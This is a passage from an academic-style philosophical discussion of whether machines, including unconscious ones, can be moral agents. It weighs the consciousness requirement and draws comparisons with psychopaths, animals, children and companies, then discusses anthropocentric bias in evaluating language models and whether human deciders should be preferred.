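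Behdadi and Munthe see a difficulty, which they call the demarcation problem, with their own approach. Any criterion that keeps machines out of a practice may also keep out some people who belong in it, and any criterion that lets all those people in may also let in some machines that do not belong. Sullins reports an extreme example from Joseph Emile Nadeau, who held that an action is free only if it rests on reasons the agent has fully thought out, and that only something that runs on strict logic can act this way. Human brains do not run on strict logic, so Nadeau concluded that suitably built robots would be the first truly moral agents on earth. Most people would reject his criterion because of this conclusion, but they would be relying on a prior belief about who the moral agents are. Behdadi and Munthe's approach needs such beliefs as much as the older debate about moral agency did.

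The approach works well for practices that require only competence. The hospital can decide whether to let the program explain itself at the case conference by checking whether its explanations are accurate and help the doctors. Such checks would not settle whether to blame the program for a death. Some philosophers think holding someone responsible is justified when it serves a useful social purpose, and on their view the hospital could ask whether blaming the program would do any good. But Behdadi and Munthe point out that the same reasoning might justify holding infants responsible whenever that was useful. Anyone who finds this unacceptable still has to say which capacities make blame fair.

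## Arguments about whether a moral agent must be conscious

Many philosophers think that phenomenal consciousness is one of the capacities that make blame fair. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (Himma, 2009) starts from conditions for moral agency that do not mention consciousness. A moral agent must choose its acts freely, unlike a man whom someone has injected with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry. It must also know right from wrong. Himma thinks this takes four abilities: having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles such as not harming innocent people, recognizing the facts that make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases.

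Himma holds that all of these capacities presuppose consciousness. He also argues from accountability, saying that praise and censure are rational responses only to something that can feel states such as pride and shame. On this view, it would be irrational to praise or censure an unconscious machine, however sophisticated its computing. But people praise firefighters who died in a rescue, and this is not irrational even though the dead cannot feel pride. Himma could answer that a dead firefighter was conscious when she entered the building. The praise would then fit because of something about her when she acted, which could be her reasons for going in rather than her consciousness.

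Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether a *philosophical zombie*, a duplicate of a human being that feels nothing, could be a moral agent. Her "moral zombie" gives to charity and insults people, but never feels empathy or guilt. When a woman tells it that it is standing on her foot and hurting her, it steps off. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the reason the woman gave, because it has never felt pain.

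Véliz argues that people considering an action imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause and feel a little of it themselves. For example, a man who pictures injuring somebody flinches. For a program that felt nothing, values would only be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. She concludes that such a program cannot value anything and so cannot act for moral reasons. In her view, today's algorithms resemble moral zombies in the few tasks they share with people, such as choosing job candidates.

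Véliz requires a moral agent to be sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure and pain, which is a narrower condition than being conscious. Delon's *Agential value* describes the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the Vulcans from *Star Trek*, who are conscious and make plans but have no good or bad feelings. These Vulcans would meet a consciousness requirement but not Véliz's, and the same would be true of a conscious machine that could not feel pleasure or pain.

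Semler replies that a being without phenomenal consciousness could have each of four capacities that a moral agent needs. She knows the opposing case well, since Véliz co-supervised her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025). No direct reply to Semler's paper seems to have appeared yet, so the best objections come from earlier work and from Semler herself.

### Action

Semler gives the example of drivers, who press the brake many times without noticing. In another example, Kaitlyn relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country when she takes her passport to Zurich, but there is nothing it is like for her to hold that belief. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and this desire need not feel like anything either. If an intentional action is one that beliefs and desires cause in the right way, then unfelt beliefs and desires can cause intentional actions.

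Desire is harder than belief to attribute to an agent that isn't conscious, because some philosophers think wanting something consists in enjoying it or looking forward to it. Semler answers that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure is an effect of the desire and not part of it. This answer works less well for looking forward to something, which people enjoy before the desire is satisfied.

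Semler's examples face a more general difficulty because Kaitlyn, Thea and the drivers are all conscious. Perhaps an unfelt state counts as a belief only because its owner could bring it to mind. The examples cannot rule this out, but Semler can also appeal to the leading theories of belief. On these theories, a belief is an internal representation, a pattern in behaviour, or a state with certain causes and effects, and none of these definitions includes feeling. Anyone who says that beliefs need consciousness has to reject all three. This is the strongest part of Semler's reply. Véliz denies that robots have desires, but her complaint about the zombie would stand even if the zombie moved its foot intentionally.

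### Moral concepts

Semler discusses Raffaele Rodogno's argument that nobody can use the concept "morally wrong" correctly without fully understanding when certain emotions are warranted. He compares a being without moral emotions to a blind woman who has a device that identifies the light frequency of everything she touches. She can make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but she cannot grasp why blue makes people calm, because the connection depends on how blue looks. *The heart of an AI* similarly claims that present AI systems cannot make proper moral judgements because they lack emotions such as sympathy.

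Semler thinks Rodogno demands too much. In Semler's view, a blind woman has the concept of red even if she misses some inferences about it, and she can still learn that blue calms people and study why. Semler's main example is pain. People have a first-person concept of pain, which comes from feeling it, and a third-person concept, which they use when somebody else is hurt. A being with only the third-person concept would know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects behavior. Semler thinks this is enough to know its obligations.

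This succeeds as an argument about having the concept. A blind woman who asks for the red jumper knows what she is asking for. But she learned the word from people who can see, and a machine would learn "wrong" from people who feel guilt and indignation. It is less clear that the machine could apply the concept to new practices without their help. People often feel that a new practice is wrong before anyone can state a principle against it. A machine would have to work this out by comparing the practice with old ones, roughly as courts extend a law to new cases. Semler accepts that it may be an open empirical question whether engineers can build an unconscious system that uses the concept correctly.

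### Responsiveness to moral reasons

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. In her example, Aleks can take a short path home and injure a bystander, or a longer path and injure nobody. He must notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it as a reason against the short path, and be able to choose accordingly. The last ability means he would choose differently if the reasons were different, for example if the short path were empty. The zombie on the woman's foot has all three abilities. It notices that she is in pain, counts this as a reason to move, and would not have moved if the foot had been a shop dummy's.

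Véliz objects that an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it can feel their pull. She quotes the philosopher David Shoemaker, who says that without feeling, all of an agent's options would be on an equal footing. Semler replies that people sometimes follow reasons they have no feelings about, and sometimes act against the stronger feeling. If a woman made a series of careful moral decisions and it turned out that no feelings had influenced them, nobody would say she had been unresponsive to reasons. Feelings can also make people worse at responding to reasons, as fear and self-interest often do.

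A person does not need a feeling for every decision. Shoemaker's claim also seems too strong, since a chess program ranks its moves without feeling anything about them. Véliz would say that ranking moves is different from valuing them. Semler thinks an unconscious agent could want other people to be well off, in the sense of having a state that steers its behaviour towards that. She adds that most philosophers reject the idea that people only ever act for their own pleasure. Véliz does not need that idea, because she can accept that people help strangers for the strangers' sake and still think they care about strangers only because they know what suffering is like. Semler and Véliz therefore disagree about whether caring is anything more than a state that steers behaviour.

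Véliz also makes the practical argument that programmers cannot foresee every exception to a moral rule. A programmer who wants a machine not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry, and the machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but other cases will always be missed. Semler answers a similar argument by pointing out that the problem lies in writing morality down as rules, and that an unconscious agent need not follow a rulebook. Language models, for instance, learn largely from examples. Véliz's remark that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons also looks weaker than it did in 2021, because users now often change a chatbot's answer by arguing with it, though Véliz could deny that this is persuasion.

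### Moral understanding

A person might respond to moral reasons by following a rulebook and have no idea why the rules are there. Semler therefore treats understanding as a separate capacity. She describes it using six abilities that the philosopher Alison Hills, her other supervisor, thinks are necessary for understanding why something is so. Take the judgement that a dentist was wrong to drill without anaesthetic in order to finish early. The explanation is that the drilling caused severe pain and finishing early did not justify it. Someone who understands this can:

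1. follow the explanation when a colleague gives it;
2. give it in her own words;
3. conclude that the dentist acted wrongly, when she hears only about the pain and the reason for it;
4. conclude that a vet acted wrongly, when she hears that he set a dog's leg without painkillers to save himself a walk to the cupboard;
5. give the right explanation, when she hears only that what the dentist did was wrong;
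6. give the right explanation, when she hears only that what the vet did was wrong.

The fourth and sixth abilities are meant to exclude someone who has only memorised the dentist case. Semler says that none of the six requires consciousness, because they are all abilities to reason and to apply concepts to new situations. This seems right, but if the six are necessary for understanding and not sufficient, there could be a seventh requirement that does involve consciousness. Semler must think that understanding takes more than producing the right sentences, because a current chatbot could probably produce them in easy cases like the dentist's, and she denies in her thesis that existing AI systems have moral understanding. She also thinks these systems lack mental states, so they have no beliefs for the sentences to express.

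Semler's example is a philosophical zombie that has harmed someone. It knows that it did wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim, but it has never felt what it is like to be harmed. She doesn't see why lacking that experience should by itself stop people from holding it responsible. Her opponents think the lack matters because a being that cannot feel cannot empathise, and they can cite some evidence about people.

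### Psychopathy and autism

Psychopaths seem indifferent to morality, and a common explanation is that they lack empathy. Kennett, in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, points out that researchers also describe autistic people as lacking empathy, although it is far from clear that autistic people share this indifference. According to Semler, Kennett infers that moral agency does not require empathy, because autistic people lack it and still deliberate and make moral judgements.

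By contrast, Elisa Aaltola argues that moral agency requires *affective* empathy (the ability to share another person's feelings), which an unconscious machine could not have. According to Semler, Aaltola infers this from the view that psychopaths have little affective empathy but plenty of *cognitive* empathy (the ability to represent what another person is thinking or feeling), while autistic people are the other way round. *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency* also compares the two groups, noting that many autistic people have moral understanding and are rightly treated as accountable, while many philosophers deny that psychopaths are accountable.

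The table compares the two groups, as Aaltola describes them, with the unconscious agent that Semler imagines.

| | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy | Conscious? | Moral agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic people | Low | High | Yes | Yes |
| Psychopaths | High | Low | Yes | Disputed |
| Semler's imagined agent | High | None | No | The question at issue |

These are rough generalisations about groups whose members vary. Even if they are accurate, psychopaths differ from other people in more than their feelings. Maibom (2005) argues in *Moral unreason* that their practical reasoning is also impaired, so people who base morality on reason can explain psychopaths' failings as well as people who base it on feeling can. Semler suggests that psychopaths might be moral agents who fully understand that they are doing wrong and do it anyway.

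The way doctors define psychopathy creates another problem. Wonderly's *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* describes it as a personality disorder that combines antisocial tendencies with deficits such as shallow feelings, a lack of empathy and an inability to feel guilt. Someone who feels little for others but behaves well is therefore less likely to be diagnosed. Low empathy and bad behaviour would go together among diagnosed psychopaths even if many people with low empathy behaved decently.

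Véliz cites research suggesting that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. This fits her view that people understand others' suffering through their own, but a third factor could be causing both the tolerance and the callousness, and psychopaths do feel pain. Everyone in these comparisons is conscious, so the evidence shows at most that human beings rely on certain feelings to be moral, which Semler accepts might be true. If Aaltola describes autistic people correctly, they give Semler some support, because they often cannot tell what others are feeling and must find out what matters morally in some other way.

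### Whether a moral agent must know what pain is like

Véliz thinks people can understand a pain they have never felt, but only if they have some sense of what pain and pleasure are like that they can extend to new cases. For example, someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour.

Semler doubts that people really understand others by extending their own experience. If someone claimed to understand depression because they had been sad, a friend with depression could fairly object. Nobody can imagine what it is like for an octopus to suffer, yet people understand that hurting octopuses is wrong, and why. But the octopus example is unconvincing, because people who worry about octopuses presumably think that an octopus's pain is unpleasant, as their own is, even if they cannot imagine it in detail.

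Semler acknowledges that her examples involve conscious people who lack some specific experience. She also concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that such a being is possible is partly speculative. People born unable to feel physical pain are held to ordinary moral standards, but they can still feel fear and grief, so they know what it is like to suffer.

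Imagine a woman who has never had an unpleasant experience and who moves to a country where people talk about "dolm", their word for pain. She learns that certain injuries cause it, that people will pay a lot to make it stop, and that causing it without good reason is a serious wrong. She could pass all six of Hills's tests on questions about dolm. But if someone asked her why it is bad, she could only answer that people try hard to avoid it, when in fact they avoid it because it is awful. An unfeeling being would be in the same position with all suffering. It could know that suffering matters, and even how much, but it would have to rely on other people to tell it why.

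This supports Véliz's view that some acquaintance with pain is part of understanding harm fully, but it does not show that a being without it cannot be a moral agent at all. Semler quotes the philosopher Lidal Dror, who argues that what matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, rather than exactly what the hurt feels like. An unfeeling being could know both of those things and act on them. Many wrongs also involve no pain, such as rigging an election without anyone ever finding out. Véliz would say that a being that cannot feel cannot value fair elections either, but this is the claim about valuing, which the example of dolm doesn't help to establish.

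Semler's unconscious agent might therefore be a moral agent but not a *full* one, since a typical adult knows what suffering is like. Semler allows that an unconscious agent might never fully grasp what makes some acts wrong, and argues only that it could grasp enough. How much it needs to grasp may depend on the decision. Not knowing what pain is like may matter less for a machine that allocates library budgets than for one that decides whom to injure.

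### The burden of proof

Semler thinks that even if she has not disproved the consciousness requirement, she has shifted the burden of proof to its defenders. They must explain why the unconscious versions of her four capacities are not enough for moral agency, or name another capacity that a moral agent needs and that requires consciousness.

The claim that a moral agent must be conscious covers every possible moral agent, so it is not enough that all the known ones are conscious. All known moral agents also have livers, but nobody has suggested how a liver would help someone act for moral reasons. Véliz does give a plausible account of how feeling helps, which partly supports the claim. She still needs to show that nothing else could play the same role, and her account of how people make decisions cannot show that by itself.

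A zombie by definition does everything a human being does, so it has every capacity that consists entirely in what someone can do. The dispute is over whether moral understanding is such a capacity, so the zombie example does not shift the burden of proof to either side. Semler acknowledges that her account of having a concept leaves out phenomenal consciousness, and she does not expect to convince philosophers who put emotions at the centre of responsibility.

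Véliz also puts a burden of proof on her opponents, but it concerns a different question. She says anyone who claims that an algorithm is sentient must prove it, because there is not enough evidence that algorithms can feel. Semler could agree, since she argues that machines could be moral agents without feeling anything.

### If nobody can tell whether a machine is conscious

If a moral agent must be conscious, knowing that a machine is a moral agent requires knowing that it is conscious, and experts disagree about what would show that. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, a view that ties consciousness to life. According to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, he is open to conscious AI only in systems that differ from today's dominant designs and are in some relevant sense alive. Functionalists think the right kind of processing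 would be enough for consciousness. The two sides could agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is conscious.

Véliz thinks that Moor's explicit ethical agents would also have to be full ethical agents, because nothing without sentience can identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. If she is right, a machine that handled unfamiliar moral problems well for years would give people evidence that it can feel. But they could equally conclude that a machine can handle such problems without feeling anything. Véliz would find it hard to rule this out, since she accepts that a creature could behave exactly like a moral agent and feel nothing.

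People can also be unsure whether a moral agent must be conscious. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a machine a 10 per cent chance of being conscious and, independently, a 50 per cent chance of having everything else a moral agent needs. If she is certain that moral agents must be conscious, she should give the machine a 5 per cent chance of being one. If she is only 60 per cent sure of that requirement, the figure rises to 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4), or 23 per cent. Doubt about the requirement can therefore matter more than doubt about the machine.

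Véliz's main practical worry is that blaming a machine would let its designers and owners escape responsibility. People can guard against that without settling whether a moral agent must be conscious. Settling that question would also not determine which jobs to give the machine. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler argues that there are grounds for leaving certain decisions to humans even if unconscious machines become moral agents.

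If people refuse to count a machine as a moral agent until someone proves it is conscious, and nobody knows how to prove that, they will exclude every machine, including any that are conscious.

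## Comparisons with animals, children and companies as a test for human bias

Adult human beings are the only moral agents that nearly everyone recognises, so philosophers have to start from them when they list conditions for moral agency. Semler warns of three mistakes this can cause. Philosophers may assume that every moral agent needs a certain capacity when they know only that it helps make humans moral agents. They may confuse moral agency with something that usually accompanies it in humans, such as moral emotion. They may also assume that all moral agents are alike, when there could be more than one kind.

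### What would make a criterion biased

A criterion for moral agency is biased toward humans if it excludes a candidate for lacking a trait that moral agents don't need, and if people adopted the criterion because humans have that trait.

A criterion may be correct even if people discovered it in human beings, just as flight requires lift even if someone learned this from birds. An unnecessary condition that insurers invented to save themselves money would be a bad one, but not because of human bias.

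Three checks can help to find biased criteria. One is to imagine an intelligent alien that reasons and behaves like the machine and also lacks the feature the criterion requires. Anyone who would exclude the machine but not the alien is relying on something other than that feature. Semler uses an alien called TJ, who speaks English and gets on with people but whose internal workings scientists do not yet understand. She asks whether it would matter if TJ's brain turned out to be made of gummy worms, or if TJ came from a laboratory rather than from parents.

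Another useful test is whether ordinary adults would meet the criterion. If many would fail, either the criterion is too strict or many adults are not moral agents, and few people would accept the second option. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, similarly claims that the usual case against machine agency relies on metaphysical assumptions that nobody has justified even for humans.

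The remaining check is to look for cases where the feature is present without the thing a moral agent needs, or the reverse. If there are such cases, the feature is only correlated with what a moral agent needs.

| Criterion | Would people exclude an alien that lacked it? | Do ordinary adults pass? | Does a moral agent need it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological origin | Probably not, if the alien reasoned well and kept its word | Yes | Not for its own sake | Biased |
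| Phenomenal consciousness | Opinions would differ | Yes | This is the point in dispute | Undecided |
| Felt empathy | Probably not, if it helped others on principle | Mostly, though they vary a lot | Probably not, though some jobs might | Probably biased |
| Independence from a maker | Probably not, if it could revise its aims | Not strictly, since genes and upbringing shape everyone | No, but it may need to be able to revise its aims | Biased |
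| Deep moral understanding | Only if it understood very little | Many would fail a strict test | It needs some understanding, but not great depth | Too strict, but not a human bias |

Biological naturalists think that only living things can be conscious. On their view, a machine falls short because it is not conscious, and living tissue matters only as a means to consciousness. The view is therefore compatible with the entry for biological origin, though the entry may seem hasty to people who hold it.

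Consciousness is the most important entry, and the checks do not settle it. A defender of the requirement can exclude the unfeeling alien along with the unfeeling machine, so she is not favouring humans as such. The remaining question is whether a moral agent needs to be conscious, which Semler and Véliz disagree about. Functionalists therefore can't use the charge of bias as an extra argument, because they would first have to show that the requirement is unnecessary, which would already settle the dispute in their favour.

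Psychopathy is the usual test case for whether moral agency requires felt empathy, but it is an unclear one. A more ordinary case is a fraud investigator who feels nothing for the pensioners a swindler robbed but sees that he wronged them and works late to recover their money. She seems to be acting for a moral reason.

The last criterion comes from a more ambitious ideal defended by Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor. On their view, machines that make open-ended moral decisions would need something close to human virtue, including a flexible understanding of what each situation calls for. This may be a sensible standard for a machine that allocates intensive-care beds, since hospitals already expect more of the doctors who do that than of ordinary people. But as a condition for moral agency, it would exclude many ordinary people who are moral agents. It is not labelled a human bias in the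 table because it is modelled on an unusually wise human rather than a typical one.

### Animals with moral motives

In an experiment that the psychiatrist Jules Masserman and his colleagues published in 1964, rhesus monkeys pulled chains to get food. The experimenters then rigged one chain so that pulling it also gave another monkey an electric shock. Most of the monkeys came to avoid that chain, and one went twelve days without pulling either chain.

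The philosopher Mark Rowlands argues in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012) that some animals act from moral motives, such as compassion, without being responsible for what they do. He calls them moral subjects rather than moral agents. The usual objection is that an animal cannot examine an impulse and ask whether to act on it, so it lacks control over the impulse, which therefore has no more moral significance than hunger. Rowlands replies that examining an impulse does not provide that control. A woman who examines her anger may have no more control over the thoughts this involves than over the anger itself. If control requires examination, she would have to examine those thoughts too, and so on without end.

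The monkeys may have found the other monkey's distress unpleasant and stopped pulling to avoid it. Even so, Rowlands gives a coherent account of how something could act for moral reasons without being responsible, though the definition of a moral agent requires both. Semler, by contrast, thinks that anything that can act intentionally and has moral concepts can do wrong, but that being *responsible* for the wrong also requires responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. A monkey that spares its neighbour out of compassion but has no concept of wrongness would be a moral subject for Rowlands, but could not do wrong on Semler's account.

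This gives only limited support to the case for machines. A monkey that goes hungry gives up something it wants, and its nervous system is much like that of people who feel compassion. Both facts are evidence about its motive. A chatbot that recommends kindness gives up nothing. It states plenty of reasons but has no known feelings, which is nearly the opposite of the monkey's case. At most, the monkeys show that a moral motive can exist without reflection, not that it can exist without feeling.

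Affection can also distort people's judgement of other beings. People bond more easily with dogs than with shrimp, and Semler warns that this can bias their view of whether shrimp matter morally. She criticises philosophers who would let a being's relationships with people decide whether it belongs to the moral community. People once excluded members of oppressed groups on similar grounds. As more people have kept pigs as pets, many people have come to believe that pigs have moral standing, but Semler thinks these friendships only revealed capacities the pigs already had.

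### Children as partial agents

Children acquire the capacities for moral agency in stages. Elliot Turiel and other psychologists have found that children of about four say that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it, but that wearing pyjamas to school is fine with the teacher's permission. They have some grasp of the difference between a moral rule and a convention, which Semler thinks is plausibly the minimum needed to have moral concepts. English courts cannot convict a child under ten of a crime, but parents still scold a six-year-old who hits his sister, and they don't think they are only pretending to blame him.

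Machines might also be partial agents, but calling a chatbot the moral equal of a seven-year-old would be misleading. Children acquire moral capacities in a fairly regular order, and they comfort a crying friend years before they can defend a principle. An observer can therefore infer the earlier capacities from a child's arguments but not from a language model's, because the model can defend a principle whether or not it has any of them.

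Scolding a child also serves two purposes. It tells him that he did wrong, to the extent that he could have known better, and it makes him less likely to do it again. Engineers who retrain a model after a bad answer are serving the second purpose, and they can do so without thinking the model is even a partial moral agent.

### Companies as responsible agents

Companies are the most useful comparison, because people already hold them responsible and hardly anyone thinks that a company itself feels anything. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that firms, courts and states can be intentional agents, meaning that they have their own beliefs and goals and can act on them.

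Social scientists cannot make sense of what firms and states do without attributing goals and beliefs to them. List thinks this is a provisional reason to accept that those goals and beliefs are real, much as physicists accept that electromagnetic fields are real because they cannot explain certain phenomena without them. The same reason does not apply to the people walking down a street at a given moment, because treating them as a single agent explains nothing.

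List's earlier work with the philosopher Philip Pettit explains why a company's beliefs are not always just the beliefs of the people in it. Suppose a company's rules require it to recall a child seat if the buckle is faulty, if such a fault would be dangerous, and if parents could not repair it at home. Three managers vote on each point.

| | Faulty? | Dangerous if faulty? | Beyond home repair? | Recall the seat? |
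|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the rules |

None of the managers thinks the company should recall the seat, but the company concludes that it should. If it then keeps selling the seat, people can fairly accuse it of ignoring its own findings, but they could not fairly accuse Ana, Ben or Cleo of that.

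In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit say that an agent is responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and assess its options, and controls which one it takes. Feeling is not among these conditions. List later extended the idea to AI, and suggests that group agents could be seen as a special case of artificial intelligence. He tentatively concludes that AI systems might, under certain conditions, be responsible moral agents and hold limited rights. In high-stakes settings, he thinks regulators should permit autonomous systems only if engineers have made them moral agents or some arrangement transfers liability for what they do. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring machines to be moral is too demanding, because such machines are technically hard to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

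The argument from explanation supports only intentional agency, and List sets further, more demanding conditions for moral agency. A car maker can meet them because it has lawyers, a complaints procedure and managers who can see that it treated a customer badly. It is still unclear whether a machine can assess its options in that way. The comparison can also count against the moral agency of companies. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä have argued that neither robots nor collectives are morally responsible, and anyone who finds it absurd to blame a robot might conclude that calling a company guilty is not quite literal either.

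### The reply that companies have conscious members

Semler points out that a company, unlike a machine, contains conscious people, even though it is not conscious as a group. Defenders of the consciousness requirement might say that the company is a moral agent only because of them. In the case of the child seat, no manager consciously reached the company's judgement, but conscious people answered each of the questions, and they knew what it would mean for a child to be hurt. The company's moral agency could therefore still depend on their understanding.

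Suppose the company replaces Ana with a program that votes exactly as she would have, then does the same with Ben, Cleo and eventually everyone else involved in its decisions. It issues the same recalls and apologies throughout. List's grounds for calling it an agent would still hold, because its behaviour would be just as hard to explain in any other way. Anyone who thinks it stopped being responsible has to say when that happened. But the gradual change does not prove that nothing was lost, since a choir that replaces its singers with loudspeakers one at a time ends up with no singers, even if the audience never notices.

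If companies are responsible agents, an agent can be responsible without being conscious itself. But companies are made up of conscious people, so they are not evidence that responsibility can exist without any consciousness at all.

A company's conscious members also matter after it has done harm. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can have the functional equivalent of guilt. It can believe that it was at fault, criticise itself, compensate the victims and change whatever led to the harm. Semler accepts that this is useful, but says that after an oil spill people also want someone to feel bad, and the company as a group cannot. Its executives can, and they sometimes take responsibility so that people have an individual to blame. A machine with no conscious parts would contain no such individual.

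### Human standards in the study of minds

Scientists who study animal minds have worried about human bias for much longer than philosophers of machine ethics have. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) uses the word *anthropofabulation* for the combined error of defining a capacity in human terms and exaggerating how well humans exercise it. For example, some experimenters compared children who sat in a familiar adult's lap with chimpanzees who faced strangers through Plexiglas. Anyone who thinks that children reason without help from their surroundings will overlook the help they get from sitting in that lap.

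Critics of machine learning say that machines need far more examples than people do, and the standard database for training programs to label pictures contains 14 million images. Buckner answers that the critics undercount the examples people learn from. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and its brain replays the experience in sleep. He suggests that it might be fairer to count this as tens of thousands of examples than as one.

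Buckner also distrusts the words "real" and "genuine". Selmer Bringsjord, who built the globe-dropping argument around his robot PERI, and his colleagues hold that real learning requires an ability to demonstrate what one has learned from formal definitions. Buckner observes that, by that standard, children do not really learn to walk. Critics can also tighten the meaning of "real" whenever an animal or a machine passes the previous test, and they could easily do the same with "genuine moral agent". Buckner thinks it is sometimes acceptable to define a capacity in human terms, since some capacities, probably including recursive grammar, are unique to humans, but that it is always wrong to exaggerate how well humans do.

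*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two further biases. One, *auxiliary oversight*, is the assumption that a model that fails a test must lack the capacity the test was meant to measure. A student who knows her subject may fail an exam because of nerves, and models can fail for irrelevant reasons too. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

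*Mechanistic chauvinism* is the assumption that a model is not really competent if it gets the right answers in a non-human way. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a program that has learned a general method for addition can add, even if no human uses that method, whereas a program that looks up sums in a table cannot, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table. They also object to definitions that include facts about what humans are made of. If "adding" meant doing something with neurons, computers could not add by definition, and nobody would need to test them. A biological requirement for moral agency has the same fault. They advise researchers to start with human capacities as a template and revise it as they learn how the models work.

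The first of these biases can distort judgements of moral competence in the same way. A model may do badly on a dilemma when it must answer with a single letter, then do well when it has room to work through the problem. The charge of mechanistic chauvinism is harder to apply to moral agency. Everyone agrees that a machine that finds correct sums by a general method can add, but Véliz would deny that finding correct moral answers by a general method makes a machine a moral agent. She objects that the machine cannot value anything, not that it gets its answers in an unfamiliar way.

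### Reading human qualities into machines

People can also be biased in a machine's favour. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) describes anthropomorphism, or attributing human traits to technology, as an automatic and unconscious response that even technical experts have. Ibrahim and Cheng analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic language was common and increasing in work on language models. They accept that such language is often useful, but think the assumptions behind it may hold research back.

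One of those assumptions is that researchers should evaluate models with tests made for humans. But an ethics exam may overstate the ability of a model that has seen thousands of past answers, because examiners designed it for students who have not. The same exam may also understate what a model can do, as the tests of nested clauses did.

Anthropomorphism affects people's attachments as well as research. Semler quotes users of Replika, a chatbot marketed as an AI friend, who know that it is a program and say they love it anyway. She does not doubt their feelings, but she denies that the relationship is genuine and compares it to a fan's attachment to a celebrity, though she allows that it may do the user good. People's affection for a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that it is a moral agent, just as the fact that people feel little for shrimp does little to show that shrimp do not matter.

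Companies have reasons to encourage this warmth. Semler points out that they profit when people use their products, and that a cute or human-like appearance can sway people's judgement of what a machine is. A company may also gain if people blame the machine when something goes wrong. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim from a passenger after the chatbot on Air Canada's website gave them wrong information about fares. By the tribunal's account, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. This argument would suit a company because a chatbot has no money and cannot go to prison. The tribunal rejected it and ordered the airline to pay.

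Companies do not always have that incentive. If AI systems could hold limited rights, as List thinks possible, their makers might have to respect those rights. A company might prefer to advertise its product as a friend but describe it as a tool in its contracts. A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check the evidence more carefully, especially if the company supplied it, but it does not make the claim false. Likewise, the human origin of a criterion does not make the criterion wrong.

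### Whether it is speciesist to prefer a human decider

People can also be accused of bias over who gets a job, however they define a moral agent. Suppose engineers build a machine with every capacity a moral agent needs. Preferring an equally capable human for the job might seem speciesist, meaning unfairly partial to one's own species.

Semler considers the principle that there is never a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a non-conscious one for making a moral decision. She calls this Indifference. If two human doctors are equally good in every relevant way, a patient has no reason to insist on one over the other, and the same might seem to hold if one of them is a machine. The version in Semler's thesis compared human agents with artificial ones. The newer wording makes it clearer that species is not what matters, because someone who rejects Indifference could still accept a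 conscious alien as a judge.

Semler rejects Indifference because of two asymmetries between human beings and machines that are moral agents without being conscious:

- *Moral status*: human moral agents are also moral patients. Semler assumes that moral patients must be conscious, so the machine could wrong people but they could not wrong it.
- *Affect*: human moral agents feel guilt, anger and sympathy. The machine could know that breaking a promise would upset someone, and count this as a reason to keep it, but it would not feel anything.

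Semler thinks the first asymmetry implies that such a machine would have to sacrifice itself to protect someone from even a minor violation of their rights, unless other people's interests were at stake. People could also destroy it whenever it wronged them, or punish it for something it had not done, if that brought good results.

Neither asymmetry matters much when a mechanic decides whether to move a customer up the queue so that she can get home to a sick cat. The customer needs her case weighed properly, and Semler thinks a machine could do that. But when a military commander decides whether to send a soldier on a mission that may kill her, Semler thinks it matters that the two share the undertaking, and that the commander feels the weight of the decision and has to live with the result. Medicine falls between these cases. A machine would be fine for a single screening, but a patient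 in long-term treatment may have reason to want a doctor who can feel for her.

Semler would also keep machines off juries. She argues that jurors should be able to have a real relationship with the defendant, and that convicting someone is a form of blame, which a machine without feelings cannot fully take part in. She also cites Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who argue that some judgements are legitimate only if the people who make them could be judged in the same way themselves.

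The argument about role reversal is better than the ones about feelings and relationships. Courts do not test whether jurors can feel sympathy, and they exclude people close to the defendant, so feelings and relationships seem to be things that jurors usually have rather than things the job requires. But a juror who convicts someone of theft applies a law under which other people could convict her, and a machine that nobody could wrong or make suffer would never be in that position.

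The commander example depends on the two candidates being equally competent. If a human commander would lose fourteen soldiers and a machine would lose ten, many soldiers would presumably choose the machine. Semler can accept this, because she claims only that there is a reason to prefer a human, and a stronger reason can outweigh it. She leaves open whether anyone has a right to a human decision. Her argument also doesn't support preferring humans to conscious machines, because both asymmetries would disappear if a machine could feel and people could wrong it.

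### Williams's defence of human partiality

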